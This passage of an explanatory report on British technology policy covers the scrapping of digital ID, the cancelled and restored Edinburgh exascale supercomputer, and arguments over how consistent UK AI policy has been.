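Some government work on digital identity continues despite the scrapping of the scheme. One Login and the GOV.UK Wallet remain, according to Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade*. One Login lets people use a single account for many public services, and the wallet stores official documents on a phone. Digital identity policy moved from the Cabinet Office to DCMS under the changes set out in the 22 July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. Starmer had already taken the policy away from DSIT, so DCMS became the third department responsible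 for it in less than a year.

The government said it would use the money intended for digital ID to help pay for a tax cut on electricity bills. Darren Jones, a former minister, then revealed that the scheme had never been costed. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official economic forecaster, had provisionally estimated the cost at £1.8 billion over three years, but noted that ministers had not identified savings to pay for it.

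These accounts are compatible, because the forecaster could publish a provisional figure even though ministers had never agreed on a detailed budget. But they make the promised saving doubtful. If departments had to find the £1.8 billion from their existing budgets, scrapping the scheme would spare them future cuts elsewhere but would not leave unused money for electricity bills. The government could settle the matter by publishing how much it had set aside for each year and which department held it.

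Digital ID has little to do with AI growth, and nobody appears to have named an AI investment that depended on it. The companies most directly affected sell identity checks, and *Digital downgrade* suggests they might benefit because they could build up the market without competing against a government app.

### The Edinburgh supercomputer

The Edinburgh case is the clearest reversal of the four, because Labour cancelled a project that had already started and then brought it back.

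In October 2023 Rishi Sunak's government chose the University of Edinburgh to host Britain's first exascale supercomputer, which it later priced at £800 million. An exascale machine reaches at least one exaFLOP at the high precision that scientists need to simulate the climate or the behaviour of a new material. AI models can work with much less precise numbers, which computers process faster, so public AI compute could reach 21 exaFLOPs in 2025 without Britain having an exascale machine for science.

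Labour cancelled the project in August 2024, a month after winning the election. It also cancelled £500 million for the supercomputers in the AI Research Resource and blamed the Conservatives for promising both without providing the money. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine.

Kyle had commissioned Clifford's action plan in July, so his department was cancelling AI computing power while Clifford was considering how much the country needed. Clifford called for a much larger AI Research Resource, and the government agreed in January 2025. The Treasury followed in June with £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh, which meant ministers had reversed both cancellations within a year.

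A lack of money explains the decision to cancel the Edinburgh supercomputer but does not fully excuse it. New governments often inherit unfunded commitments, and reviewing them is reasonable. However, ministers could have paused the project until the next spending review instead of cancelling it and restoring almost the same funding ten months later. Installation had been due to begin in 2025, so researchers lost at least some of the time they had expected to have on the machine.

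Other public compute projects faced less disruption. Sunak's government announced Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, in 2023, and it opened under Labour. The £1.3 billion of cancellations did not affect it because it was already funded.

There is no evidence that the Edinburgh cancellation changed any private investment decision. The government was paying for the machine, and most of its users would have been researchers. The cancellation could still have made suppliers more cautious about bidding for public projects, but no company seems to have said it did.

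### The charge of inconsistency and the reply

Critics see a pattern in these cases and treat the closure of DSIT as another example. Industry groups protested most strongly about that closure. *Digital downgrade* calls Burnham's division of technology policy a backward step and argues that practical problems are already casting doubt on the growth zones. Opposition politicians have attacked the government's record on Stargate UK and copyright.

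That closure left it unclear who was responsible for at least one policy. On 15 July DSIT began asking companies whether the government should take a position on the sovereignty of British data, meaning who controls it and which country's laws apply. Burnham abolished the department six days later. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (2026) pointed out that the official fact sheet did not specify who would handle the responses, which were due by September. The newsletter nevertheless called moving AI policy to the centre of government defensible, and said the change might strengthen the policy.

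The main counterargument is that Britain's largest AI programmes have survived these changes. Sunak created what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, Starmer kept and renamed it, and Burnham gave it a bigger role. On 30 November, Burnham credited Sunak with setting up what he called "a global asset". The growth zones and the Sovereign AI Fund are newer, but both continued after Starmer left office, and the fund received more money in Burnham's first Budget.

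This is a good reply, but it is easy to overstate. Power has passed between parties only once since 2023, and the zones and the fund have survived only a handover from one Labour prime minister to another. A Conservative or Reform UK government might treat them very differently. Their survival is also weak evidence of results, since a growth zone can last for years without a working data centre.

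Most of the programmes that lasted already had staff, money or equipment before the change of leadership. The copyright exception and the AI bill were still proposals, which made them easier to drop or postpone. The Edinburgh supercomputer did not fit this pattern, which makes it the critics' best example. Announcements alone have been a poor guide to which British policies will last, so a company deciding whether to rely on one could reasonably ask whether ministers have signed a contract or passed a law.

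Business use of AI grew while government policy was still changing. According to Office for National Statistics figures cited by Information Matters, the share of firms using AI, among those with at least ten employees, rose from about 12% in late 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. Most of these users relied on free or off-the-shelf software, much of it probably American, so they had little reason to care about the Edinburgh supercomputer or the AI bill. A company planning a £2 billion data centre is more exposed to political change because it needs decades of stable rules on energy, planning and tax.

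Even if inconsistent policy had driven an investment away from Britain, that would be hard to prove. Companies rarely announce projects they decided not to pursue, and a firm that publicly blames policy may be bargaining for a better offer. Outsiders can trace what went wrong at Loughton, but none of the four policy changes has left a comparable record of a lost investment.

Frequent changes also make it harder for people to influence policy, because they must keep finding new officials to talk to. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball that they would now have to speak to three times as many people. But she expected technology policy to become less prominent under Burnham, and thought this might be welcome after six years of what she called "absolute breathlessness".
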